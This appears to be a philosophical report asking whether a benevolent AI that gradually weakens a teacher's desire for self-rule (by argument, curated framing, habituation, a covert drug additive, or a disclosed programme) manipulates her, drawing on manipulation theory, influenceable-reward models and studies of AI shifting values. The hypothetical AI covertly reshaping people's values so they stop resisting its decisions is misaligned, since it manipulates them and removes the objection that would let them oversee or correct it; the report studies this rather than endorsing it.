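# Would it be manipulation for a benevolent AI to weaken people's desire for self-rule?

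## What is the case, and what must a theory of manipulation decide about it?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people think, want or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, where one person gives another reasons, and from coercion, where one person forces another to comply, but they agree on little else about it. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the first English record of the word in this sense to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Some later work grew out of a debate about "nudges", the small changes to displays, forms and defaults that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hoped would steer people towards better choices without removing any options. A nudge typically affects a single decision, such as which dish someone takes in a cafeteria. In the broader case considered here, an AI that truly serves human welfare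 gradually makes people care less about deciding for themselves, and the question is whether it manipulates them by doing so.

### Ruth's ten years

Ruth is thirty-eight, teaches chemistry and likes to run her own life, which sometimes leaves her worse off. She manages her own pension savings rather badly. She once turned down a good flat because her brother had found it for her. When the council planned to close a swimming pool, she went to every meeting and was most annoyed that officials had settled the matter before asking anyone.

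Then her town starts using an AI that is better than both Ruth and the council at working out what will make people's lives go well. Ten years later, it picks her investments, doctor and holidays, and settles most of what the council used to argue about. Ruth's life is better than it was. She could take any of these decisions back tomorrow, and she knows how. But she no longer minds who makes them, and when a younger colleague asks whether this bothers her, she finds the question slightly odd.

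The AI brought this about on purpose. It saw that Ruth and her neighbours would live better if it decided more for them, and that the only drawback was that they would mind. So it set out to make them mind less.

The case stipulates that the AI is right about welfare and sincere, with no owner's profit or ambition of its own behind what it does. Ruth and everyone else can still reason and refuse. Only their desire for self-rule weakens. Ruth is as curious as before, as stubborn about chemistry and as fond of her brother. These are generous assumptions, and whether an AI would really have such a motive or such powers is a separate question. The case also assumes that the AI has not overlooked any loss of welfare, though some readers will think that deciding for oneself is good for a person whether or not she cares about it. We make this assumption to see what objection remains.

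So far the story leaves out how the AI did it. There are five versions.

In *argument*, the AI gives Ruth only true information and sound arguments, and it selects the arguments that persuade her. It shows her what her pension would have earned if she had left it alone, and asks what she gains by choosing for herself.

*Selection* involves no falsehood either, but the AI chooses what Ruth sees, when she sees it, and how it is framed. On Sunday evenings, when she has a pile of marking, it shows her stories of people who felt relief at handing over their finances. It rarely shows her stories of people who were proud of muddling through.

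In *habituation*, the AI says very little. It makes it easy and pleasant for Ruth to hand over decisions, first about the shopping, then the bills, then the holidays, and each time she gains a free evening. Doing these things herself remains as hard as it was, but after some years she no longer wants to do them.

In *direct alteration*, the AI changes the desire physically, without working through the person's thoughts or experiences. For example, an ingredient in Ruth's daily migraine tablet weakens her desire for self-rule a little each month.

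The *disclosed programme* is the same as habituation, except that the AI announces it beforehand, an informed majority of the town agrees to it, and anyone may refuse. Ruth reads the leaflet, sees the box that would exempt her, and leaves it blank. In the other four versions, the AI does not announce its aim.

### What fades and what stays

In this report, the desire for self-rule means how much people care whether they, rather than someone else, decide about their own lives and shared affairs. It differs from the ability to decide and from the power to do so. A prisoner can keep the desire and the ability after losing the power. Someone with dementia may still want to run her own affairs, and have the legal right to, after losing the ability. Ruth at forty-eight has the ability and the power but does not care about using them.

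Recent public argument about AI has mostly been about whether people should give decisions away, whereas Ruth's case is about whether anyone may make people stop wanting to keep those decisions. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He wrote in a post that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human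 control over to AI*).

Polls do not isolate the desire very well. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) reports a Censuswide survey of 2,000 British adults, of whom 34% would give AI agents no control over their lives. Another 27% preferred an AI that prepares an action and waits for a person's approval. Some of this reluctance is presumably distrust. A person who refuses because she expects the AI to make mistakes would change her mind if it proved reliable. Ruth at thirty-eight would still have minded even if the AI were reliable, as she did with the flat.

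Weakening the desire for self-rule is peculiar because it removes the attitude that would lead a person to object. If the AI had locked Ruth out of her pension account, she would have protested, and her protest would have been a sign that something was wrong. If the AI removes the desire first, she doesn't protest, and an observer can learn very little from her silence. Asking Ruth doesn't help much either. At thirty-eight she would have refused the change because of the desire it was going to remove, and at forty-eight she approves of it because the change itself produced her approval.

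The most similar familiar form of manipulation is probably gaslighting, in the sense of making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes it among ten everyday tactics and adds that it may leave its target more open to further manipulation. Ruth has also become easier to lead, but she need not have a false opinion of herself, because her judgement about pensions really is worse than the AI's.

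### Neither persuasion nor coercion

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, introduces the usual contrast between manipulation, coercion and persuasion with two men who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her unless she pays. Rick, who works for a charity, tells her why he thinks she ought to help people in need. Cody tries to coerce her and Rick tries to persuade her, but neither tries to manipulate her. Valerie can see what each man is doing, and each engages her capacity to deliberate, though Cody does so only to overwhelm it.

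Nobody threatens Ruth in any of the five versions, and the only burden of refusing is having to decide for herself, so we can rule out coercion fairly quickly. Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion. Defining it as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion would include smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview, which are Cohen's examples of influence that does not go through reasons and that hardly anyone would normally call manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of drawing the line properly the demarcation problem. They point out that a purely negative definition also requires clear accounts of persuasion and coercion, which philosophers do not have.

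Deception alone does not settle whether an act is manipulation. Todd borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead. He deceives them, yet "manipulates" seems the wrong word. Rudinow explained this by saying that the man exploits a goal the travellers already have and does not try to change their goals. Todd finds this inadequate, because a man who lied that the road to Pinsk was closed would change their goal and still only deceive them. In Ruth's case, by contrast, the AI does change one of her goals, and in several versions it tells her nothing false.

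Even with honest argument, it can be unclear where manipulation begins. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a speaker who wants to persuade a listener of something he believes is true and justified. He withholds a fact that she might take as important evidence against it, because he fears that it would mislead her. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". The AI would be doing this if it left another AI's notorious blunder out of its case to Ruth because it thought she would give it too much weight.

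Honest influence can also be strong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The participants, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. These were technical choices made during a single task, which is very different from changing a basic value over ten years. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can determine the direction of someone's thinking while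 arguing in good faith.

An AI cannot avoid influencing people. *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* gives the example of a butler AI that must either give a man his breakfast or let him go hungry, and knows what will follow from each. Some defenders of nudges suggest that if every menu steers people somewhere, choosing where is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Likewise, Ruth's desires would have drifted over ten years under some influence or other, but the AI chose the direction.

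### A guilt trip and a new mind

The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes ordinary manipulation from global manipulation. A guilt trip is ordinary manipulation. When a mother sighs about her lonely weekends until her son agrees to visit, he feels some guilt and changes his plans, but the rest of his mind stays the same. Global manipulation reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, usually by extraordinary means, and is discussed mainly in the literature on free will. In Todd's example, a team of neuroscientists secretly implants a chip in a man's brain and induces desires in him by remote control.

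Philosophers there use such cases to test what a person needs to be responsible for an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out Derk Pereboom's version, which has four cases in which a man commits a murder. In the first, manipulators control his brain from moment to moment. In the second, they program him long beforehand and then leave him alone. In the third, his community indoctrinates him from early childhood. In the fourth, he has a normal upbringing in a world where earlier causes fix everything that happens. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that if the first man is not responsible, neither is the last. Harry Frankfurt accepted the opposite result, that a person is responsible for what she does after a manipulator has given her an entirely new character. His claim is about the target's responsibility,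 so Ruth could be fully responsible for signing away her pension decisions even if the AI manipulated her into it.

Ruth's case lies between the guilt trip and the chip. Apart from direct alteration, the AI's methods are ones that friends, newspapers and shops use every day, and most of Ruth's mind stays as it was. But they change a basic value, one that used to shape how she responded to anyone who tried to decide things for her. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses an example by Alfred Mele with the opposite combination, an exotic method and a small effect. Carl has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages at him that produce about one extra urge a day, always resistible, and Carl gives in to about 5% of them. The strangeness of a method is therefore separate from the depth of its effect, and an account that handles guilt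 trips well may not have been designed for either the chip or Ruth's case.

Todd points out that the neuroscientists manipulate their victim much as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, yet it would be odd to call them *manipulative*, which names a vice in people's dealings with one another. This matters for the migraine tablet, because someone could find the tablet worse than any amount of nagging and still hesitate to call it manipulative.

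### Two questions, and the main answers

According to the encyclopedia, a theory of manipulation must answer two questions: which influences are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong all things considered, since an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems to act rightly. A milder view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always some reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. On this view, the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work as well.

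An answer to one question limits the answers to the other. If manipulation were every influence besides persuasion and coercion, and were also always wrong, nobody could permissibly influence anyone except by giving reasons. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, calling the AI manipulative could not explain why its influence was wrong. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate this second difficulty with complaints about social media. It is safer to treat the questions separately, because the AI might be justified in manipulating Ruth, or might wrong her without manipulating her. Whether it can wrong her at all when everyone is better off is part of the evaluation question.

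Cohen reports that the most popular idea of what makes an influence manipulative, which goes back to Lawrence Stern, is that it bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) similarly counts an influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Rudinow defines it in terms of deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Robert Noggle holds that the manipulator induces a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a choice against the target's better judgement.

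Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Michael Klenk says that people manipulate when they do not care whether their method reveals to the target any reasons for what they want from her. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King pointed to pressure short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses.

Most of these writers assume that a manipulator acts intentionally. The AI in this case acts as intentionally as a machine can, since it picks its methods in order to weaken people's desire for self-rule.

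Felicia Ackerman and Cohen doubt that any definition will cover all the cases. Cohen thinks people call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating someone like a mechanism, and that the resemblance comes in degrees. On that view, there may be no sharp line between the arguments about Ruth's pension and the ingredient in her tablet.

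## Why would a benevolent AI weaken this desire, and could it?

Simple arithmetic explains the AI's motive. Suppose one of Ruth's decisions, such as where to put her pension savings this year, adds 7 units to her welfare if she makes it herself. If the AI makes it, the savings do better and the decision adds 10 units, minus whatever Ruth loses by minding that the AI decided. Let d be how much she minds, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as she did at thirty-eight), and suppose that minding fully lowers her welfare by 5 units. A decision by the AI then adds 10 − 5d units.

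At thirty-eight, Ruth's d is 1, so the AI's decision would be worth only 5, less than the 7 she gets by deciding herself, and a benevolent AI should leave the pension to her. It should override her only if 10 − 5d exceeds 7, that is, if d is below 0.6. If d falls to 0, the AI can decide and Ruth gets 10 instead of 7. An AI that maximises welfare will therefore weaken her desire whenever doing so loses less than 3 units of welfare.

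Lowering d from 1 to 0.6 does nothing for Ruth, because the AI still has no reason to take over, but each further reduction of 0.1 gains her half a unit. An AI that starts lowering d therefore has a reason to lower it to 0. Ruth also makes many decisions, while any loss from making the change occurs only once. Even a loss of 300 units would be made up after a hundred decisions like this one.

The AI might do better to teach Ruth about investing. If lessons raised the value of her own decision to 9, weakening her desire would add only 1 more. The incentive to weaken it depends on the gap between Ruth's ability and the AI's, which widens as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI's decision were worth 13 before subtracting for how much Ruth minds, the AI should take over even at d = 1, since 13 − 5 is still more than 7. Getting her to stop minding would then add 5.

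### Whose desires count?

Ruth's pension counts as 10 in the sum because at forty-eight she no longer minds the AI running it. It is worth 5 by the desires she had at thirty-eight, and by those desires the change has left her 2 units worse off.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts in steps. At each one, the system chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In the usual version, the reward function represents what a person wants and never changes.

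Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. In Ruth's case, θ is d. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Ruth's is ambiguous because the best policy at d = 1 leaves decisions to her, while the best policy at d = 0 takes them over.

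Their own example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy material at −100 at first, and at 100 once he believes it. If the AI scores each step by the desires Bob has at that step, showing him the material scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. The total is positive from the third step, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will always convert him.

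They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of desires and a predictable, irreversible switch from one to the other. If the average reward after the switch can be higher than the best average without it, an AI that scores each step in this way and plans far enough ahead will make the switch. Ruth's case fits if d can only be 1 or 0 and can't return to 1 after reaching 0, since she averages 10 after the change and 7 without it.

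Counting only the desires a person starts with also has odd results. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he becomes. Similarly, if Ruth grew tired of managing her money for reasons of her own, an AI that counted only the desires she had at thirty-eight would refuse to take it over.

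The paper compares eight objectives of this kind. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming that changing her desire has a small one-off drawback and that without the AI she would go on minding.

| Objective | Desires that count | Does the AI weaken Ruth's desire? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Yes, if enough decisions follow | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
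| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Yes | Permits anything she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | No | Holds her to desires she may outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | No | The AI cannot help her to better desires |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No | May leave the AI little it can do |
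| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the present step only | No | Limits planning, and some bad influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | No, but if the chosen set is d = 0 it takes over while she still minds | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below having no AI | No | Often only doing nothing passes |

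Only two of the eight objectives lead the AI to weaken Ruth's desire, but both resemble methods in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender system to maximise engagement over time amounts to using the real-time objective. They compare the final objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. The strictest objective, ParetoUD, would still allow the investment lessons, because Ruth benefits from them whether or not she minds who decides.

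The mathematics doesn't determine which objective to choose. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the numbers can make the same influence look desirable. Suppose d measured Ruth's fear of dentists, and 10 − 5d were the value of having a tooth treated. Most people would thank a therapist who brought d down to 0. If the two cases differ, they differ in whether the change in the person is legitimate, which the formula doesn't represent.

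In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) ask how an AI should be allowed to change people's desires over time. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They want developers to govern how these develop under an AI's influence, so that the changes stay within bounds and people endorse them on reflection. The layers fit habituation well, since the AI gives Ruth something she wants now, a free evening, and over the years a deeper commitment weakens. Requiring endorsement helps less, because Ruth at forty-eight does endorse the change. Limiting the size of each step would not protect her either, unless the total were also limited, because the AI needs only a small change each month.

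### What the cost of minding consists of

Whether the AI has made Ruth better off also depends on what the 5 units are. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, and each group treats the number differently.

Hedonists think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. For them, the 5 units represent Ruth's irritation, which is gone once she stops minding, so the sum is correct. What she wanted at thirty-eight matters only so far as it affects how anyone feels.

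Desire theorists think welfare consists of getting what one wants, but they disagree about when one has to want it. If only present desires count, Ruth again gets 10. If her earlier desires about her later life also count, with a weight w between 0 and 1, she gets a weighted average of 10 and 5, which is 10 − 5w. The gain disappears once w reaches 0.6. It isn't obvious what the weight should be. A man who wanted to drive trains when he was six has lost nothing by becoming a dentist, but a woman who hoped never to let others run her life may well have lost something if she ends up content to let them.

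A third group holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and many of them count autonomy among these goods. If running her own life is worth *a* units to Ruth, the AI's decision is worth 10 − 5*d* − *a*. When *d* is 0, the AI's decision is better than her own only if *a* is less than 3. In the test case, *a* is stipulated to be 0. Anyone who thinks *a* is really 3 or more should conclude that a benevolent AI would have no motive to weaken her desire for self-rule.

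The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026 was partly about how much value deciding for oneself has apart from its results. According to Mills, Amodei and others think people would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep control once AI had proved better than anyone at averting disasters. But Amodei also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even though AI would make better choices, which suggests that he gives deciding for oneself some of this value. Castro reports that Amodei, in his reply, distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car.

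Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report. Neither article mentions anyone proposing to make people mind less. But in the sum above, a handover is bad for Ruth only because she minds it, so an AI that shared the enthusiasts' view would have to treat her minding as an obstacle.

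### Can AI change what people value?

There is good evidence that AI can change opinions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can influence people as much as human-written content does in experiments. Values are harder to change than opinions because they are more general and normally shift over years. Ruth could change her mind about one pension fund in an afternoon and still care just as much about who chooses her fund.

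In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found effects on moral judgments that lasted two weeks. They asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to raise low ratings and lower high ones, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

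Among the 26 people whose low ratings were meant to rise, the average went from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 people who returned, high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

One weakness of the study is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they could not have drifted like this. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, though a comparison group with equally extreme ratings would have been more convincing. A verdict on one manager is also narrower than a value such as the desire for self-rule. The experiment bears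 only loosely on argument and selection, because the AI in Ruth's case is not allowed to use anything false and this chatbot had no such restriction.

An AI can also shift people's priorities without trying. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Three quarters of them first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-generated text.

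Afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task. Talking took nearly four minutes longer than reading, which may explain some of the difference.

This is the closest evidence on selection, because a chatbot that recommends nothing still selects which considerations to raise and how much to say about each. It does not show that chatbots weaken the desire for self-rule, because the shift came mainly from self-enhancement, the values concerned with achievement and power. Self-direction belongs to a different group in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which the questionnaire follows.

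The best study of habituation is Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. With OpenAI's help, they had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The study had no group that went without AI, but it assigned topics at random. People told to discuss personal matters moved towards AI by 11.6 percentage points, while those told to discuss impersonal ones hardly moved.

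Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience, and then got one or the other at random. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect held even for people who had said they would rather talk to a human.

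These are changes in stated preference, and they may have an innocent explanation. After talking to the AI, people thought it was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. They may have learned something about the AI without changing what they care about, just as Ruth could learn that the AI is good with pensions and still mind letting it choose.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), the odds that participants would want to delegate more rose by 22% with each further task in a session, but their trust in the AI showed no similar trend. The result is exploratory, and the participants may simply have been getting tired.

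### What real conversations show

Laboratory studies cannot show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential for distorted value judgements counted as severe if, for example, a user systematically left moral questions to the AI. Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind.

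Sharma and colleagues also looked for distortion that had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. Their method relies on signs within the conversation, such as a user regretting a message that the AI wrote and they sent. It could not detect a change like Ruth's, because she has no regrets. They acknowledge this limit, noting that people can similarly lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

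In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average. A company that trains its AI on approval could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgement, as with the real-time and final objectives. These conversations are relevant to habituation, but users usually asked the AI to decide, and no AI was trying to change them.

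None of these studies tests direct alteration or anything like a disclosed programme. Some indirect evidence suggests that disclosure would not stop the influence. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even though the experimenters had warned them about it.

None of them measures the desire for self-rule itself, either. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), most studies record intentions or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in important decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of which activities people would hand to AI agents, calls for long-term studies of whether people keep the same limits on AI's authority after it has served them well. Such a study would need to follow people for years and repeatedly ask them whether they would still want to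 decide for themselves if they were certain that the AI would decide better.

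## Does it bypass or subvert people's reason?

On the account of manipulation that goes back to Lawrence Stern, whether the AI manipulated Ruth depends on whether it bypassed or subverted her reason. According to Cohen, a manipulator bypasses someone's reason by using a method that doesn't involve it, such as whispering messages to her while she falls asleep. The manipulator subverts her reason by involving it but making it work badly, for example by presenting a correlation as proof of a cause.

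The view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason is attractive partly because it fits many cases. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, a hidden message to drink Coke would move viewers without any deliberation, and this would clearly be manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The view also explains how manipulation differs from rational persuasion. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, suspects that people's moral beliefs add to its appeal. People think that manipulation is wrong and that giving reasons is harmless or even admirable, so they infer, mistakenly in Gorin's view, that nobody can manipulate by giving reasons.

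Joseph Raz's version of the account emphasises subversion. He says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits Ruth's case well, because the AI changes one of her preferences and leaves her options alone. But to tell whether the AI has perverted the way Ruth forms preferences, we need to know how people properly form them, which is difficult to establish.

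Eric Cave describes a narrower kind of influence, "motive manipulation", which works through motives that move a person without her awareness rather than through her "concerns", the things she consciously favours. In his example, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove when they are halfway to the theatre, so she turns back and they miss the opening. Cave also counts "crude behavioral conditioning" as motive manipulation, but he does not claim that all manipulation is motive manipulation.

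Ruth's desire for self-rule is a concern in Cave's sense, since she knows that she likes to run her own life. His account classifies the AI's methods by the motives they use to weaken that desire. In habituation, the AI offers her free evenings, which she consciously wants. In selection, it relies on her being tired on Sundays, when relief appeals to her more than pride does, and she probably doesn't notice the effect. The migraine tablet doesn't work through any motive, so Cave's category doesn't cover it, although it seems the plainest case of bypassing someone's reason.

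### Gorin's four readings

Gorin asks what "bypass or subvert" could mean and, for each meaning, looks for a case of manipulation that it leaves out. He starts by describing a person's rational capacities, which enable her to assess and revise her beliefs by basic logic, judge her options by her own beliefs, values and preferences, adjust all of these in light of new information, and act on her judgement about what she has most reason to do.

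Ruth can do all of this at forty-eight as well as she could at thirty-eight, so the AI has done no lasting damage to her reason. It may still have manipulated her, depending on its method, because the account is about the process of influence, and an influence can bypass someone's reason without damaging it.

On the most literal reading of "bypass", a manipulator **does not engage the target's reason at all**. The standard examples come from the literature on free will, such as Harry Frankfurt's imaginary neuroscientist who can control a man's choices through his brain. Gorin replies with a case he calls Election. A presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God quotes Scripture in his speeches to win over religious conservatives. They conclude that he is like them and vote for him. His manipulation worked only because they were able to draw that conclusion, so it did not bypass their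 reason.

In Ruth's case, only the tablet clearly fits the literal reading. Argument and selection both require her to read, compare and think. On that reading, guilt trips and nagging would not count as manipulation either, because their targets still deliberate.

On a looser reading, the manipulator **actively interferes with reason** by causing a mental state that stops it from working properly. The companion with the stove can no longer act on her own decision to see the play. Gorin adds the example of officials who want more power. They use a compliant media to frighten the public, then present a bill as a security measure. Frightened citizens give safety too much weight, and the bill passes with little opposition.

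Gorin's counterexample is a case called Futile Treatment. Ms Jackson is ninety, has perhaps six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a curable ailment that isn't threatening her life. Her doctor has already decided to give the treatment to somebody younger or healthier, but he doesn't want to upset her. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% do not, and she decides that it is too risky. Gorin argues that the doctor manipulated her by using a bias she already had, not one he caused.

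Selection falls outside this reading in the same way, because Ruth's tiredness on Sundays comes from her marking, not from the AI. More surprisingly, the tablet falls outside it too, because caring less about self-rule doesn't stop anyone from thinking clearly. A defender of this reading therefore has to keep the literal one as well.

Gorin then tries defining subversion by what reason is for. On a narrow view, reason is for helping people achieve their own ends, and a manipulator **hinders it from doing so**. This covers Ms Jackson, whose aim was to improve her health and live as long as possible. It also covers selection, if the AI's arrangement of the stories made the difference. Suppose Ruth would have kept control of her finances if she had read the same stories on a Saturday morning, mixed with stories of people who were proud of muddling through. Then the timing and the mixture persuaded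 her to give up something she cared about.

Whether the tablet subverts Ruth's reason depends on which of her ends count. It works against the ends she had at thirty-eight, but her reason serves the ends she has at forty-eight well. The earlier ends must be the relevant ones, because otherwise a manipulator could escape the charge by changing his victim's ends completely.

One objection to the narrow view is that manipulation can help people achieve their ends. Gorin imagines a doctor who uses the same framing effect to get a severely depressed patient to choose in line with her own considered judgement, which her depression makes hard to act on. The framing leads her to make the choice when her reason can't. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, though not wrongly.

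His other objection is a case called Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and that he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself. James exploited no bias and did nothing to disturb Jacques's thinking, and killing himself was rational given what Jacques believed and valued.

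Perhaps Jacques's reason still failed him, because he should never have thought that atheism was a reason to die. On a wider view, reason serves to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, and a manipulator **hinders their response to objective reasons**. James did this by exploiting Jacques's mistake. The philosopher Claudia Mills holds a similar view, that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But Gorin offers two cases of manipulation in which the reasons are good.

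In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. To make her believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising people who lie. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. If she later read his journal, Gorin says, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, although everything he told her was true and she was right to act on it.

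In Global Warming, a candidate named Green wants to be president only to cut emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on this, so she adopts the most popular position on every other issue, whatever she thinks of it, argues for these positions persuasively, and wins. Most of the people who voted for her oppose her climate policies. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the correct ones, so her voters had good reasons to support them and acted on those reasons, but he still thinks Green was manipulative.

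If welfare is all that matters here, the wide reading has the strange result that a benevolent and well-informed AI could hardly subvert anyone's reason. The AI is right about Ruth's welfare, so each of the five methods leads her towards what she has most reason to do. Even the tablet might not count as subverting her reason, because it could substitute for reasoning as the frame did for the depressed patient. A defender might sensibly answer that replacing someone's reason is one way of hindering it, but this returns to the literal reading, where objective reasons play no part.

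### Can a sound argument manipulate?

Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. A manipulator wants reasons that work, and good ones often work best. If he is right, the AI could be manipulating Ruth even when it only argues with her. But his conclusion depends on whether Green and the man in Trust Me are manipulators, and whether their targets were reasoning well.

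A defender of the bypass-or-subvert account could say that Green deceived her voters and so subverted their reasoning. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, draws on a distinction between deceiving people and keeping them in the dark. A customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she wants a rope has not deceived anyone. Withholding information can be deception when someone clearly expects to be told, or when there is a promise or a professional duty to tell them. Voters expect candidates to say what they mainly intend to do in office. Green's voters reasoned well about the policies she advertised, but they had no chance to weigh the one she cared about.

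The Trust Me case is harder to explain away because the man never tells the lie. Gorin adds that the plan gives the woman no real reason to distrust him, since he will be abroad before he can carry it out. Still, she comes to believe that he is honest when he isn't, and a defender could count this as a false belief he set out to produce.

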